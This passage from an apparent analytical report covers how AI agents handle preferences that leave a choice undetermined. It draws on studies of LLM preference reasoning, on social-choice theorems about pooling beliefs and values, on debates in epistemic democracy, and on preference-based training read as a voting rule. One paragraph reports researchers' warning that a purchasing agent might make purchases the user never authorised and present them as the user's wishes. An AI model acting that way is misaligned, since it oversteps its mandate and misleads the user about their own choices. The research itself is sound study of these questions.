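Most decisions mix facts and values, so the test works best on parts of a decision. But when a decision is split up, separate votes on linked questions can contradict one another, as the three judges' votes did.

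### Preferences that do not determine an answer

An agent has to notice when the user's wishes don't settle a choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b artificial preference lists, most with 50 to 200 items, and asked questions that the lists did not always answer. The simplest questions were about an item's position, which has no answer if the list omits the item. Others were about which of two items or bundles a person preferred, or how many people preferred one item to another. When a question had no answer, a reply counted as correct only if it said so.

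The questions about bundles are the closest to shopping. Suppose a user ranks a lamp first, then a chair, a shelf and a mat, and no item makes another more or less useful. The user then prefers the lamp and the shelf to the chair and the mat, because they prefer the lamp to the chair and the shelf to the mat. But the ranking doesn't show whether they prefer the lamp and the mat to the chair and the shelf. That depends on whether they prefer the lamp to the chair by more than they prefer the shelf to the mat.

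With complete rankings of 50 items, all four models were right every time one bundle beat the other item by item. When neither bundle beat the other this way, GPT-5.2 recognised it 17 per cent of the time and the other three models never did. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was the only item in it and the other bundle held many lower-ranked ones, sometimes more than twenty.

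Choosing the bundle with the favourite item can be a sensible guess, so Hosseini and colleagues rescored the replies and also accepted those that stated the assumption openly. The best model still reached only 23 per cent. The guess is also hard to defend when the alternative is twenty other things the user likes.

The format of the lists did not cause the problem either. When the researchers used ordinary sentences to describe a person choosing a meal, GPT-5.2 recognised none of 60 undetermined comparisons and gpt-oss-120b recognised about one. Both models answered every matching determined question correctly.

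Voting would not have helped much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b recognised none of 60 undetermined comparisons as such at a temperature of 0 and none at 1, so their samples would usually have agreed on an answer that the preferences did not support. A program that treats agreement as confidence would then buy the bundle without asking the user. GPT-5.2 recognised 17 per cent, but if that rate applied to every comparison, a vote over 25 samples would recognise one as undetermined less than once in 10,000 times.

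In another task, the models saw a set of pairwise preferences over 100 items and had to say whether the person preferred one item to another. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, a chain links A to C and the answer follows. If no chain links two items, the answer is undetermined. With 150 stated preferences, and chains of nine where a chain existed, the percentages of correct replies were:

| Model | No chain, open question | No chain, "not enough information" offered | Chain, open question | Chain, "not enough information" offered |
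|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |

Offering the extra option removed every error on pairs without a chain, but it also made Claude abstain on many pairs where the answer did follow. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b have excellent results in the first column, but they often stopped searching too early and answered "unknown" even when a chain existed. An agent built on either model might ask users questions they had already answered. Each figure comes from about 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

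Letting the models write and run programs eliminated the errors that came from long lists. But every answer to the undetermined bundle comparisons was still wrong, because the models wrote their assumption into the program.

The researchers also set tasks with complete preferences but no solution. One was to pair members of one group with members of another so that no two people from different pairs would each like the other at least as much as their own partner. If everyone is indifferent among all partners, any pairing fails this condition. When the models were allowed to give an empty answer, they were better at detecting impossible cases, but they also declared many solvable cases impossible.

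Hosseini and colleagues warn that a purchasing agent with these habits may do things the user never authorised and present them as the user's wishes. None of their experiments included a purchase, though, and an agent could ask for clarification before it acts. The results also may not hold for newer models.

### A desk that both samples would buy

An agent could keep facts and values separate by pooling its samples' probabilities into one estimate and their valuations into another, then choosing the option with the highest expected value. This method can reject an option that every sample prefers.

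Suppose the listing says only "solid wood", so the desk may be oak or pine. Two samples consider buying it, and each counts not buying as 0:

| | Probability of oak | Value if oak | Value if pine | Expected value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.9 | +2 | −8 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = +1 |
| Sample 2 | 0.1 | −8 | +2 | −0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = +1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Both samples support buying, but their averaged expectations and values do not. Sample 1 supports buying because it combines an expectation of oak with a preference for oak, and sample 2 does the same with pine. A vote on the action alone would be unanimous and wouldn't show that the samples support buying for different reasons.

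A different way of pooling will not solve the problem in general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that choose by maximising expected value and set these conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values.
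- If all members share the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another. (Pareto optimality.)

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for probabilities can meet all three, meaning the group takes its probabilities from one member whatever the others believe. Even that isn't enough in the desk example, because the desk still scores −3 if the group adopts sample 1's probability of 0.9 but averages the values. The group would also have to adopt sample 1's values, or come very close to doing so.

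The disagreement about the wood can be much smaller. Suppose sample 1 gives oak a probability of 0.55 and sample 2 gives it 0.45. Sample 1 values oak at +0.95 and pine at −1.05, while sample 2 values oak at −1.05 and pine at +0.95. For each sample, the expected value of buying is then 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.45 × 1.05 = +0.05. But the average value is −0.05 for both oak and pine, so the group would reject the desk whatever probability it used. If the group gives the two samples unequal weights, other values produce the same conflict, as long as each sample's values have some weight.

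Letting the group leave some options unranked does not always save it from having to ignore a member. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider a range of probabilities and find some more plausible than others. If the group must respect every unanimous preference and its members' values differ enough, it has to ignore someone unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone finds most plausible. For example, two samples might both accept any chance of oak from 40 to 60 per cent, but if one finds 55 per cent most plausible and the other 45, the group has to ignore one of them.

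Another way out is to drop the requirement that the group follow every unanimous choice. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, defend this with the example of a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. Each will fight only if he puts his own chance of winning above five sixths, so both can prefer the duel only if their beliefs contradict each other. The philosopher Philippe Mongin had called this spurious unanimity, and Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to endorse it.

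Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group has to follow its members' shared attitude only when everyone agrees about the probabilities involved. Under this weaker condition, the group's probabilities and values are weighted combinations of the members' own. The group in the desk example may then use the averages and decline to buy. They report that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described the same problem among experts in 1968 and also favored using the averages.

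Another drawback of taking a plain average of probabilities is that the result depends on whether the program averages before or after updating on new evidence, and that order shouldn't matter. Suppose two samples give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 that the desk is oak, so the plain average is 0.7. A clearer photograph then appears that is twice as likely if the desk is oak as if it isn't. Updating the average gives 0.82, but updating each sample first and then averaging gives 0.81.

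*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that, under mild conditions, a group can both maximise expected value and update correctly only if it averages values and combines probabilities geometrically. With equal weights, the group takes the geometric mean of the odds. Here that gives 3 to 1 before the photograph and 6 to 1 after it, whether the group combines the odds first or updates first. In the original desk example it still gives an even chance of oak, so the score stays at −3.

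### Guesses about the user's taste

The problem changes if the values +2 and −8 are guesses about what this user would enjoy. Sample 1's guess is now that the user likes oak and dislikes pine, and sample 2's is the reverse. They can't both be right, and the user could say which is wrong. The condition about unanimous choices is also no longer compelling, because the samples have no stake in the result and the goal is a desk the user will like.

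Pooling then estimates how happy the user will be, but the program still has to pool correctly. Suppose it gives the two samples equal weight, making oak and pine equally likely, and the two tastes equally likely. If the wood is unrelated to the user's taste, the desk suits the user half the time, and buying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3. This is the same figure as before, but it is now a forecast, which the user's reaction could prove wrong.

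The figure would be different if the wood and the taste were connected. Suppose that one of the samples is right about both, and that each is equally likely to be the right one. On sample 1's view, an oak lover has a 90 per cent chance of getting oak, and on sample 2's, a pine lover has the same chance of getting pine. Buying is then worth +1. To rely on this figure, the agent needs some reason to expect the desk to match the user's taste, such as the user having saved the listing after looking at the photographs. If the agent itself chose the listing for its price, −3 is the better estimate.

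In practice, the agent can ask the seller about the wood and the user about their taste. If the chance of a match is one half, an agent that learns both and buys only when they match gains +1 on average, compared with 0 for never buying. If the values were the samples' own and not guesses about the user, learning the wood would settle the disagreement about the wood, but sample 1 would still favor an oak desk and sample 2 would still object to one.

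### Whether questions of value have correct answers

So far, this report has treated votes on value judgments as having no right answer whenever no finding could settle them. Many philosophers would object. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and a claim can be true even if there is no way to check it.

Epistemic democrats need something similar, because they defend democracy for its ability to reach correct decisions. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, sets out the philosopher Joshua Cohen's three elements of the view: a standard of correct decisions that doesn't depend on the vote, votes that express beliefs about what meets that standard, and people who adjust their beliefs partly based on what others believe.

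Mulligan argues in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* that most political disputes, and perhaps all of them, are searches for truth. Many resemble doctors choosing the treatment that will save a patient, even though they look like friends choosing a restaurant. For example, a city might have to choose between renovating its libraries and founding a ballet company. If its residents agree to pick whichever project would make the city happier, their question has a correct answer, even though the choice seems to be a matter of taste. A majority vote in which residents back their own favourites might get that answer wrong.

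The same approach often works for purchases. "Which desk is better?" may have no answer, but the agent can instead ask "Which desk will the user still be using in five years?", which does. Someone has to choose the new question, though, and people may disagree about which one to ask. A person who cares about looks and a person who cares about durability won't both accept five years of use as the measure.

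Mulligan replies that even a vague common goal, such as justice, is enough. He imagines that God reveals the true principles of morality and that they condemn abortion. Anyone who knew this and kept campaigning for abortion, he argues, would have no excuse. The thought experiment may well show that people on both sides believe there is a correct answer, but it doesn't give them a way to find that answer by observation. The test for split votes can't refute Mulligan, because it sorts questions by whether people could check the answers, and some correct answers may be impossible to check.

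Being unable to check the answer still matters for voting, because the jury theorem favours larger groups only if their members are competent. Measuring how often a model is right about speed and privacy would require already knowing the right answers. If realists are correct that there is a right answer, more votes help when the model is competent and hurt when it is biased. If there is no right answer, more votes do neither, and the tally can look the same in all three cases.

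Mulligan expects poor judgment to show in the quality of political results, which people can then improve. This is plausible for a policy meant to prevent floods, but less so when people disagree about what counts as a good result, since they would have to judge it by the very values in dispute. Schwartzberg asks epistemic democrats to test their models against evidence. She also proposes a more modest theory, which treats votes as judgments worthy of respect without assuming an independent standard of correctness.

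Pluralists deny that every conflict of values has a best resolution. The philosopher Sterling Lamprecht imagined a commander who could protect either the cathedral at Chartres or the lives of some of his soldiers. To a pluralist, both are real goods and no common measure ranks them. Mulligan accepts pluralism and admits that it rules out searching for the correct answer in such cases. He adds that it may also be a problem for defenders of fair voting, because fairness would be one more good to weigh against the others.

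Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, rejects the idea that a policy can be correct independently of what citizens want. He would return to an older view that voting is valuable because it lets governments try to give people what they choose. He draws on the philosopher Everett Hall, who took it on faith that whatever a person freely chooses is good, and equally good whoever the person is. This is a reason to count the user's choice, or the two housemates' choices, but not obviously a reason to count samples, unless a sample is also a free chooser.

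Ronald Dworkin's position, which Horn discusses, lies between these views. Dworkin called a question choice-sensitive if its right answer depends mainly on what the people concerned prefer. Whether a town should build a sports centre or a road is one example. Capital punishment was his example of a choice-insensitive question, whose right answer doesn't depend on how many people favour it. Most choices between desks are choice-sensitive, and the preferences that count are the user's. But if a seller's prices are low because it uses forced labour, the user's preference for low prices doesn't settle whether the agent should buy. Someone who agrees can accept that the question has a right answer and still doubt that a vote among samples will find it.

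### Conflicting ratings treated as noise

The same issue arises when developers train a model, before any user asks it to buy anything. In a common method, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. A program fits a score to each answer, and the developers train the model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats conflicting ratings as noisy observations of a single truth. If one rater prefers a short answer and another a long one, the method in effect assumes that both are trying to measure the same quality and that at least one has measured it badly.

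The assumption does little harm when raters largely agree. It also suits factual disagreements, since a rater who preferred an answer with the wrong delivery date would accept correction. But two raters may agree on every fact in a pair of answers and still disagree about whether an agent should prioritise speed over privacy. The fitted score then combines their preferences, and the designers may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule.

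If the data cover every pair and each answer can have its own score, fitting the usual Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 45 per cent against A but every comparison with C, so it averages 72.5 per cent. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. This method favours answers that few people strongly dislike, which may be a reasonable compromise or may reward blandness.

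Developers often replace the individual ratings on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A now comes first. The step has reversed the result, even though it looks like data cleaning and the raters haven't changed their minds. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) likewise observes that training objectives can act as voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when designers intend to stay neutral.

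Training can then turn a narrow division among raters into a wide one among samples. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend the fast service or the private one, and 55 per cent of raters prefer the fast one. In the idealised version of the method that Halpern and colleagues describe, the fitted scores make the odds of recommending the fast service

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{\beta}$$

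to 1, where β measures how strongly training favours higher scores. With β = 10, the model recommends the fast service in 88 per cent of samples. A vote of 25 samples then recommends it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, to users who would have sided with the other 45 per cent of raters as well as to those who would not.
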